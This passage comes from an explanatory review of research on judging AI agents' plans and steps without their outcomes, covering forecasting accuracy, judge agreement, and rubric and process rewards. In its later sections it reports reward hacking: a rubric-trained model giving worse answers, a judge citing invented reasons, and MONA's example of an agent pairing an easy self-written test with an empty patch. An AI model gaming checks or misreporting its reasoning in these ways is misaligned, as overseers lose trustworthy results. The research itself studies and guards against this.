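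When the same models saw the finished patch, their AUCs were slightly lower, at 0.55, 0.58 and 0.51. These differences could be due to chance, but one case suggests how a patch might mislead a judge. Before seeing any code for a new dark-mode setting, a model estimated a 45% chance of success and named a technical detail the agent would probably get wrong. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models also had no written plan to assess, so the results mostly concern how well a model can tell hard tasks from easy ones.

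### Five current models and 288 ideas

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on ideas for specific changes to a program. The ideas came from eight past contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with tasks such as recognizing dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each contest, the starting point was a program that would have placed near the middle of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, then two more to each of the four resulting programs, and implemented and ran them all. That made 12 ideas per model and contest, or 288 in total, of which 269 were usable.

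The researchers asked for half of the ideas to lower the score while still reading like honest proposals, so that the results would include both increases and decreases. Five models then predicted the new score from the contest description, the current code and its score, the idea, and the code that implemented it. Because the contests use different scoring scales, the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes in that contest.

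| Model | R² | Slope | Direction right | Estimated share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results explain. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they fall on a straight line. In the paper's breakdown, roughly 43% of the ideas raised the score, so a judge that always predicted a drop would have been right about the direction at most 57% of the time. All five models did better than that, and their accuracy rose when the team left out ideas that changed the score by less than 0.25σ.

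The slope measures how much the predicted change grows with the actual change. When an idea raised the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2σ and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large effects.

The models underestimated the ideas that turned out to matter most, but the gains they predicted were still too large on average. A forecaster with incomplete information should predict smaller changes than the most extreme ones that occur, and a well-calibrated forecaster's slope equals its R². Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61 is steeper than its R² of 0.49. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change for each σ of predicted change, which is 0.80σ for Opus 5.5 and 0.62σ for Kimi K3. An agent that allocates its experiments by these forecasts should therefore expect smaller gains than predicted.

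### What a forecast is worth when choosing an idea

The last column of the table comes from a formula for an agent that has many ideas and can run only one. It assumes that predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, which is the square root of R². Let m be the average height of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of n ideas then lies mσ above the average idea. The idea with the highest prediction has a prediction that is m standard deviations above the average prediction, but only a fraction r of that lead carries over to the result. Therefore

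gain of the top-ranked idea / gain of the best idea = rmσ / mσ = √R²

Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, so its choice brings √0.49, or 70%, of the best idea's gain over the average idea. With ten ideas, the best lies about 1.54σ above the average and Opus 5.5's choice lies 1.08σ above it. The share is the same for any number of ideas, and because it is the square root of R², weak judges are more useful than their R² suggests. Kimi K3's R² is only 0.13, but its choice still brings 36% of the best idea's gain.

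Both gains are relative to the average idea, which may itself lower the program's score. If it lowers the score by 0.5σ, the best of ten ideas raises it by 1.04σ and the judge's choice raises it by 0.58σ, or 56% as much. The normal distribution is also a rough fit, because most of the ideas barely changed the score and a few changed it a lot.

R² may differ in practice. Half of these ideas came from a request to make the program worse, and telling them from the others may be easier than ranking ideas that were all meant to help. But the team ran each idea only once, so random variation in training limits how well any judge could predict the results.

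Accuracy also depended heavily on the contest. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on a contest about detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on one about dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on a contest with tabular data to 0.02 on one about classifying leaves. A judge's average over several contests is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a new one.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, while the other two models barely changed. The same three did worse when they saw only the idea, without the code that implemented it. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of the differences between context conditions were within the margin of error, but Opus 5.5's total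 improvement when given all the information instead of the idea alone was clearly outside it.

The three models that had written the ideas showed no sign of favoring their own, with an average difference of 0.01σ (−0.06σ to 0.08σ). Two models also each implemented a separate set of 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within 0.25σ of each other. Most ideas therefore have a fairly definite result for a judge to predict, at least when the description is specific.

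A judge can accurately forecast the gain from a flawed plan. In one contest in the study, programs predict whether strangers on an internet forum will grant a request for free pizza. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, close to the actual gain of 2.75σ. But a request has a giver only if someone granted it, so the column reveals the outcome and would be useless for judging a new request. Kimi K3's forecast, a drop of 0.54σ, was much less accurate, even though a careful reviewer should have rejected the change.

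### Picking the better of two candidates

In other studies, judges compare two candidates instead of predicting a score. For *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks and formed 18,438 pairs. The judge received the task, a written report on the data and both programs. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time, so the judges were not just favoring complexity.

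On a smaller set of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 56.7% when it saw only the task and the code, and 61.3% when it also saw the data report. With a report on the wrong data, accuracy was 56.8%, which suggests that the judge used the report's information about the data. Choosing among more candidates was harder, and the judge picked the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

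Running both programs and choosing the one that measured better performance for itself on data held back from training picked the program with the better final test score only 72.2% of the time. The better judge achieved about half as much improvement over guessing, in seconds rather than hours of computing.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave their judges more information by showing them earlier programs from the same search and their scores. The judges then compared 1,000 pairs of new candidates. The better candidate in each pair was the one that eventually led to the best test score, either directly or after further changes. Individually, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in 64.7% to 67.4% of pairs. When another model read the reasoning of all three before deciding, accuracy reached 69.4%.

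The team also let a judge run small pilot experiments before predicting, such as training on part of the data. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with five minutes of computing and 84.0% with four hours. This judge is no longer fully blind, because a pilot reveals a rough version of the outcome.

Under the same normal model as before, a pairwise accuracy can be converted into an R²:

share of pairs right = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π

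An R² of 0.49 corresponds to ranking 75% of pairs correctly. The table uses the formula in reverse to estimate how much of the best candidate's gain each method would bring. These estimates are rough because both teams left out pairs that were too close to call, which makes the judges look more accurate.

| Study | How the candidate is chosen | Pairs right | Implied share of the best candidate's gain |
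|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | More complex program | 50.8% | 3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 27% |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% | 35% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Running both programs | 72.2% | 64% |
| Foster and colleagues | One judge | 64.7–67.4% | 44–52% |
| Foster and colleagues | Three judges combined | 69.4% | 57% |
| Foster and colleagues | Judge with five-minute pilots | 78.5% | 78% |

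Foster and colleagues then directly measured how much a judge helps an agent. On 20 research tasks, an agent wrote 15 candidates at each step and ran one of them. With random choices, its average score was 0.684, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The score rose to 0.711 when the same 27B model that wrote the candidates also judged them, and to 0.729 when the judge could run pilots. Running every candidate and keeping the one that did best on held-back data gave 0.748, without counting the extra computing time. The judge alone achieved 42% of the improvement from running every candidate, and the judge with pilots achieved 70%. Both gains over random choice were only just statistically significant. With either judge, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score that it reached in 24 hours with random choices.

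### Judges that have learned from other plans

A judge that cannot see a plan's outcome can still learn from the outcomes of similar plans. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked language models which method had won on more benchmarks. Without extra training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 51.9% of pairs, and the other models did about as badly. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs and their winners, GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. It also beat a panel of human experts on a small subset.

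Foster and colleagues' results show that the untuned scores are out of date. Those scores were also a little better than they look, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in a different order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under that rule, a judge that guessed separately each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and kept its answer would score 50%.

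The tuned judge may have learned partly from superficial features. Wen and colleagues generated 289 descriptions of how the methods it preferred differed from those it rejected, such as being more specialized. The judge was right 81.3% of the time on average when the winner matched the description, and 68.5% of the time when the loser did. On 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had since tested, the judge was right 63.6% of the time, but that sample is too small to rule out guessing.

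Small models can learn the same skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on most of them. Under the same strict rule, its accuracy rose from about 25% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for an untuned GPT-5. On leaderboards for other subjects, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the tuned model did no better than GPT-5 (45.7% against 46.0%).

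Mule and colleagues also trained versions that had to write out their reasoning, rewarding them mainly for naming the right winner. One version was right 72.7% of the time but stopped giving reasons partway through training, and when the team penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another scored 71.4% while often giving reasons such as that one idea was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. These judges learned to predict winners without learning to explain what was good or bad about an idea. A developer who wants to reward sound plans could not rely on their critiques or detect the problem from their accuracy.

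Past results can improve a judge's predictions without fine-tuning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, put records of earlier experiments in the judge's prompt. They drew on 2,653 real experiments, most of them changes to how small language models are trained. They measured how closely the judge's ranking of new experiments matched the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Claude Opus 5's average across five research settings rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the prompt included records from the same setting. In a separate test, its average rose from 0.63 to 0.73 with records only from other settings.

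In one setting, the records mattered more than the choice of model. With records, the weakest of 13 models ranked experiments slightly better (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

Past results can mislead a judge that applies them mechanically. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would improve one training program because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But that program already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse, without seeing any records of past results.

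Learning from the results of other plans changes what blinding protects against. Luck in one run cannot affect the score of a plan that has not run yet. Good and bad luck also largely cancel out over many past runs, but consistent measurement faults do not. If tests regularly reject correct fixes, or if columns that leak the answer regularly raise contest scores, a judge that learns from those results will come to favor plans that suit the faulty measurements.

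A judge's own choices can also distort its experience. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studies a research loop in which a judge ranks proposed changes and only the top one runs. The paper reports that as such a loop accumulates its own successes, its judgment about what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable. This may be because the loop gets no results for the plans its judge rejects.

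## Whether scores of unexecuted plans are consistent and match experts

A plan score can predict success poorly and still be a fair rating of the plan. Before trusting it as a rating, a designer would want to know whether the same judge gives the same score when asked again, whether different judges agree with each other, and whether they agree with experts. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others. A judge that gives every plan a 3 is consistent, but its scores don't separate good plans from bad ones. Several judges can also agree with each other because they make the same mistake.

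Researchers report the results with four statistics:

- Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, for any number of raters or repetitions. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
- Cohen's κ corrects the agreement of two raters for chance. If they agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c).
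- Spearman's ρ measures how closely two raters put the same items in the same order, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship.
- F1 averages precision, the share of a judge's yes answers that people also gave, and recall, the share of people's yes answers that the judge also gave. The average is harmonic, so a low value of either pulls it down.

### The same judge, asked again

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet score each run five times on each of six qualities. In these runs, agents searched the web to answer research questions. A person also scored each run, and a second checked those scores.

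| What the judge scored | α over five repetitions | Correlation with the human score | Same rating as the human (three levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.93 | 0.62 | 36% |
| Choice of tools | 0.91 | 0.90 | 87% |
| Use of tools | 0.88 | 0.71 | 73% |
| Following the plan | 0.83 | 0.92 | 86% |
| Logical consistency | 0.73 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Quality of the plan | 0.63 | 0.67 | 70% |

Plan quality was the least repeatable score, both by α and in absolute terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, plan-quality scores had an average standard deviation of 0.171 across repetitions, about three times that of efficiency scores. α alone would not show this, because it also falls when the runs are all about equally good. On a separate set of coding runs, efficiency scores varied slightly less between repetitions than they had here, yet their α was only 0.62. A judge can find a redundant search in the record,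 but to decide whether a plan was the best available, it has to come up with the alternatives itself.

Consistent scores do not necessarily match human ratings. The efficiency scores were the most stable of the six but matched the human rating in only about a third of runs. Jia and colleagues suspect that the judge kept deducting points for errors unrelated to efficiency.

A program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt, favoring versions whose scores vary less, produced a prompt with more detailed scoring rules. The new prompt raised α for plan quality from 0.63 to 0.81. The program searched only for stable scores, so the higher α is not evidence that the judge got better at recognizing good plans.

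The plan-quality judge in this study could see how the plan had worked out, because it extracted the plan from the record of the whole run. A judge that reads only the plan may be more or less consistent.

### Yes-or-no questions about research plans

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, tested judges on plans that nobody had carried out. They took 200 papers highlighted by a leading machine-learning conference and had a model extract the research idea from each. Other models then turned each idea into a research plan, and a judge graded the plan using a list of yes-or-no questions written for that paper. For example, one paper studies whether a model still gives useful answers after a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety rules. One of its questions is whether the plan defines a measure of usefulness after such an attack. GPT-5's plan did, and the judge answered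 yes.

To check the judges, two people separately graded 30 plans, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 88.4% of the questions, and their κ of 0.768 implies that they would have agreed on half by chance.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes answers for each human yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.937 | 1.04 |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.887 | 1.07 |
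| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 0.837 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.819 | 1.22 |

The last column is recall divided by precision, and is approximate because Huang and colleagues averaged both over the papers. All five judges were lenient, meaning they wrongly answered yes more often than they wrongly answered no. GPT-5 gave about 4% too many yes answers, and GPT-5-mini gave about a third too many.

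*CalibratedRubric* (2026) also found that judges of open-ended answers were lenient, giving a positive label in 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47% for people. The judge that Oota and colleagues used for household plans was lenient too. A judge that overrates all plans equally can still rank them correctly, but it will approve some that it should reject. Judges can also be too strict. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that judges reject more plans, both good and bad, when they review longer runs of unexecuted steps.

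An F1 of 0.937 means that GPT-5 and the human graders found nearly the same things in the plans. It doesn't show that a plan with many yes answers is sound, because that depends on the questions. Eight researchers rated how well such questions covered the essentials of a plan, and every section averaged at least 4 out of 5. But a model had derived the questions from the finished papers, so they favor plans that resemble research already known to have worked. Hindsight could therefore still affect the scores through the rubric, even though the judge saw no results.

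Questions about coverage also favor long plans, which have more room to mention the items in the rubric. When Huang and colleagues allowed longer answers, the plans of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher. Length does not fully explain the scores, because GPT-5 kept its lead even when its plans were short.

### Ratings of household plans and chemistry experiments

Experts and judges agree less when rating how well a plan would work. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had agents plan household tasks when some tools were missing and the user objected to some methods. Three judges rated the unexecuted plans from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Eight annotators with PhD-level training then rated the final plans from 240 conversations.

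More than 80% of the human ratings were within one point of the judges' average. For six of the eight qualities, the human ratings matched that average exactly in at least 60% of cases. The exceptions were physical plausibility and effectiveness, which require the rater to predict what would happen if someone followed the plan, unlike rating whether a tool is common in a household.

Judges can still catch gross physical errors. GPT-5 proposed juicing an orange by freezing the segments, laying them on two chopsticks over a glass and letting them drip. The judges gave this plan an average of 2 out of 5 for physical plausibility, and a human reviewer explained that most of the juice would stay in the pulp.

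Being within one point is a loose standard here, since a plan passes the benchmark only if it averages at least 4 on each quality. Only one person rated each plan, so there is no agreement between human raters to compare with. Liu and colleagues also report an average standard deviation below 0.30 between the three judges' scores, but they calculated it after averaging each judge's scores over all of a model's plans. This averaging can hide disagreement about individual plans. If one judge gives two plans a 5 and a 1, and another gives them a 1 and a 5, both judges average 3.

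*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) measured agreement on individual plans and compared it with agreement between experts. Its agents had to identify which of 20 possible mechanisms was driving a simulated chemical reaction. In each round, an agent proposed an experiment and explained it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated the explanation from 0 to 2 without seeing the experiment's result, and the study excluded each judge's ratings of its own model's work. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently rated 60 of the proposals.

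They rated predictive reasoning (whether the agent predicts how the result would differ between mechanisms) and experiment design (whether the proposed experiment tests that difference).

| Quality | Between the two experts (ρ) | Expert 1 and the judges (ρ) | Expert 2 and the judges (ρ) | Between the two judges (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Experiment design | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

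The last column comes from a larger set of 400 proposals. On predictive reasoning, the judges agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On experiment design, which is closer to what a plan score should measure, the experts agreed more with each other than with the judges. The margins of error are wide with only 60 proposals, so this gap is only suggestive.

The scores looked much more reliable when Kuroki and colleagues averaged them for each of the ten agents. The two judges then ranked the agents almost identically (0.96 for predictive reasoning and 0.98 for experiment design). A judge's scores may therefore be reliable enough to compare agents but too noisy to choose between two plans.

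The sample also provides little evidence about how the judges score bad designs. Among the 48 proposals that neither judge's own model had written, both judges gave full marks to 21 designs, and each expert agreed in 95% of those cases. But no design received a 0 from both judges, so it is unclear whether they would recognize a worthless one.

An explanation can also improve without the experiment improving. Kuroki and colleagues gave nine of the agents a new prompt telling them to spell out their reasoning, including contrasting predictions. Scores for predictive reasoning rose for all nine, but the share of mechanisms they identified correctly changed by −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

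Experts may not agree on soundness either. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents that explain how parts of a neural network work and propose ways to check the explanation. Agreement between judges and people on how sound those checks were was only κ = 0.48, and people agreed less with each other on soundness than on other qualities. The team kept the rating for qualitative analysis but dropped it as an official measure.

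### Why specific yes-or-no items raise agreement

Suppose two people rate the plan for the Django bug from 0 to 3. Both notice that it doesn't include a test for the enormous year. One considers this minor and gives a 3, while the other gives a 2. They disagree only about how much the flaw should count. If the rubric instead asks whether the plan names the error to catch and whether it includes a test for the reported date, both will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The rubric's designer has already decided how much each answer counts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) similarly explains that yes-or-no checks remove the need to interpret degrees.

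*ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured how removing partial credit affected agreement between judges and people on reports written by research agents. The macro-F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three possible grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Part of that rise is due to chance, because random guessing scores higher with fewer grades. If all grades were equally common, guessing would score about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. On that assumption, agreement still improved after correcting for chance, from about 32% of the distance between guessing and perfect agreement to 46%.

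Specific questions help only if judges can answer them consistently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 judges compared items overall and on 87 specific attributes. When each judge read a comparison once, pairs of judges agreed on 76.7% of the overall preferences and 76.5% of the attribute comparisons, so asking about specific attributes did not increase agreement. Agreement was 81.0% on a core set of 20 attributes, chosen because individual judges detected them often and gave the same answer when the order of the items changed.

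Clearer rubric wording can make judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into short clauses and had a model rewrite the ones that five judges disagreed about most. On news summaries, agreement between the judges (α) rose by 0.069 from about 0.58, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (−0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The judges probably came to share the editing model's interpretation of the rubric, which may differ from the experts'.

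Listing the clauses without rewriting them slightly lowered agreement between judges on the summaries, from 0.577 to 0.556. The judges still gave one overall score for each quality, so they had to decide how much each clause counted.

Dropping disputed items worked better than rewriting them. When *CalibratedRubric* kept only the items on which judges tended to agree, agreement with people rose from 0.604 to 0.743 on one benchmark. But the rubric then covers less. This could be a serious problem for plans, because the items that judges and people find hardest, such as whether the plan would work, are often the most important. A rubric with only easy questions could consistently give good scores to plans that mention the right things but would fail.

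### Plan quality and plan adherence

An agent can follow a bad plan or abandon a good one, so Oota and colleagues scored plan quality and plan adherence in separate model calls. The quality judge was not shown the run. It checked whether the plan covered the goal, chose suitable tools and used them in supported ways, put clear steps in a sensible order, used the information already given, and avoided wasted effort.

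To score adherence, the judge received the goal, the plan and the record of the run. It broke the plan into steps an agent could carry out and looked for evidence that the agent completed each one. Its instructions were to ignore whether the plan was good and whether the task succeeded. If the agent explicitly revised its plan, the judge compared the agent's later actions with the revised version. Both scores ran from 0 to 3, and the judge was never the model that produced the run.

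Highly scored plans did little to raise success when the agent was free to depart from them. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3. When the plan was only part of the prompt, the agent carried out its steps in order in 27% of runs and solved 48% of the tasks, compared with 44% when it wrote no plan. Qwen3.6's plans averaged 2.76, and it solved 54.0% of the tasks with a plan and 53.5% without one.

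DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose to 64% when software made it carry out its plan one step at a time and revise the remaining steps as it went. The plans' average score was again 2.84, so it did not reflect the improvement.

Agents found long plans especially hard to follow. In ALFWorld, they carried out the steps in order in 37% to 50% of runs with a four- or five-step plan, depending on the model, but in only 5% to 21% of runs with a six- or seven-step plan. A rubric that rewards coverage could therefore favor longer plans, which agents are less likely to follow.

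An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. If it planned to take a mug from the counter but finds the mug in the sink, it should change course. People also disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators separately judged whether agents had kept to the structure of their plans in 100 runs, and they agreed on 71% of the runs (κ = 0.35). The question was yes-or-no but broad, and the annotators had to decide for themselves how much deviation to allow.

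Jia and colleagues' judge gave more consistent scores for adherence than for plan quality, and its adherence scores were also closer to a person's. This may be because the record shows what the agent did, whereas judging a plan's quality partly requires prediction. Their figures for human agreement may be inflated, though, because the second person checked the first person's scores instead of scoring the runs independently.

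A judge that scores adherence to the plan needs evidence of what the agent did, including tool outputs, so it can often infer the outcome. A designer can add an adherence score and still hide the outcome from the plan-quality judge by using a separate call for each score.

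## Rewarding plans and steps without their outcomes

A developer can use a plan score as a training reward. Under GRPO, the model writes several plans for one goal and a judge scores each of them. Training then makes plan i more or less likely according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where rᵢ is the plan's score. Only differences within the group matter, so a judge that overrates every plan by the same amount does no harm. Uneven errors are more damaging. If the judge overrates long plans, the model learns to write long plans.

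Researchers have built rewards of this kind for research plans that nobody carries out and for the individual steps that agents take. An overseer scores each step by how useful it is likely to be.

### Rubric rewards for research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. They wanted a method that would also work in fields such as medicine, where trying out plans from a model still in training would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical.

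Their goals and rubrics came from published papers, including 6,872 on machine learning. For each paper, Llama 4 Maverick wrote up to three candidate tasks, each with a research goal, a 15-item rubric and a reference solution. Claude 4 Sonnet then cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best task for each paper. One goal was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some items in its rubric repeat requirements from the goal, such as running without manual work. Others check for features the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

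The grader was a frozen copy of the model from before training. It saw the rubric and the reference solution, which the plan writer did not, because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a good one. For each item, the grader listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or wasting effort. The plan earned credit for the item only if that list was empty. The reward was

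reward = items satisfied / total items − format penalty

The penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required tags, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfied seven of ten items scored 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans had grown much longer in early runs.

The grader saw no results, but the model that wrote the rubric had read the finished paper. That model was told to leave out specific results that nobody could have predicted. Its choice of rubric items can still reflect hindsight, as it can in *Idea2Plan*.

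### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. Three experts assessed the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
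| Which is a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The three experts were unanimous on 33 goals and preferred the trained model's plan on 31 of them. By comparison, three people who each independently favored the trained model 70% of the time would be unanimous on about 37 goals and favor it on about 34 of them. The experts therefore agreed that the trained model was better on average, but there is little evidence that they agreed on which goals it did better on. Tied scores may have hidden some agreement.

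The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. Their ratings of individual plans agreed only weakly with those of three stronger judge models (κ = 0.297). A reward this noisy can still improve a model, because training averages over thousands of plans.

The grader probably caused the lower scores for clarity and feasibility. During training, the frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no part in the reward, rated them as less so. After about 120 training steps, the frozen copy's overall scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them, and the plans filled up with unnecessary details. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. They could spot the problem because they had a stronger judge for comparison, which a developer training the strongest available model would not have.

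The general guidelines and the specific rubric items used in grading both contributed to the improvement. In tests with a 4B plan writer, Claude judged that plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with both. The share was 20.9% when the grader had only the guidelines and 19.8% when it had only the specific items. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%.

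Improvements also carried over between fields. A model trained only on medical goals scored 15% higher, in relative terms, on machine-learning goals. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned what makes research plans good in general. The evidence for this transfer comes from language-model graders, so the models may also have learned what such graders score highly across fields.

### What a rubric can miss

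A model may be able to satisfy a rubric item by restating the goal. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked a model which rubric items it could infer from the goal alone. It could infer 31% of the items in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set and 34% in their set of recent preprints. Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% in their own dataset by writing each question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design.

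The 31% is an upper limit on what paraphrasing could earn. The real figure may be much lower, because Goel and colleagues' grader withheld credit if the relevant part of the plan was vague. A lenient grader would be easier to satisfy with a paraphrase. Some items should still test the goal's stated requirements, since a plan ought to meet them.

A complete and correctly applied rubric would solve these problems, but no rubric lists everything that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained on medical questions learned to satisfy its rubrics but gave worse answers. Three leading judge models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but without them the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The rubrics had omitted important failures. Rubric rewards do not always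 make answers worse, since Goel and colleagues' experts preferred their trained model, but only a comparison made without the rubric can reveal when this happens.

Nobody carried out the research plans, so Goel and colleagues' results cannot show whether the plans would work. The 73.4% for better research outcomes is the experts' forecast, and such forecasts can favor the wrong ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas written by experts or by a language model, and ratings fell significantly more after execution for the model's ideas than for the experts'. That study compared a model with people, so it doesn't imply that the trained model's lead over the version before training would disappear if the plans were carried out.

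### Rewarding the steps of an agent that acts

Outcome-blind rewards can also train agents that carry out their plans. In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) trained one model to choose web searches and code runs, while a second model wrote the final answer. A judge rewarded the first model if its tool calls were complete enough to answer the question, and fixed rules penalized repeated or faulty calls. On 925 runs labeled by people, the judge of tool calls was right 74.6% of the time, and a judge of final answers was right 65.3% of the time.

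The trained 8B model, paired with an untrained answer writer, matched the reference answer on 51.6% of a set of difficult public questions. An agent trained on a judge's ratings of its final answers did so on 45.2%. The second agent also had to learn planning and answering together, so the reward was not the only difference. Because its reward came from a judge, the comparison does not show how rewarding tool calls would compare with rewarding verified answers.

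Hiding the final answer does not stop an agent from exploiting its reward over several steps. Suppose the agent that repairs Django's date field also writes the tests that grade its patch. It could write a test with an ordinary date, which the existing code already handles, then submit a patch that does nothing. The easy test earns little by itself, and the empty patch would fail a proper test, but together they earn the full reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. If training credits the easy test with the reward the patch earns later, the agent learns to write easy tests.

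### The MONA objective

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It changes which rewards count towards an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

The state is the situation the agent acts in, and r(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the reward for the action itself. E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Everything inside the brackets comes from later steps, so the agent can learn any early action that leads to more reward later, even if nobody understands why the action works.

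MONA removes the later rewards and adds an approval term:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The immediate reward rᴵ is what the action earns right away. The approval rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. "Myopic" describes the training, which optimizes only one step ahead, while "non-myopic" describes the overseer, who also considers later steps.

Without an overseer's approval, an agent trained this way would have little reason to do anything that helps only later. For example, reading the code of the date field fixes nothing, so it earns no immediate reward. The overseer can still approve of it, because a programmer who has read the code is more likely to write a good patch. The overseer must predict this without seeing what the action led to. Otherwise, later results would affect the early action's reward through the approval, and the agent would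 again have an incentive to set up a hack.

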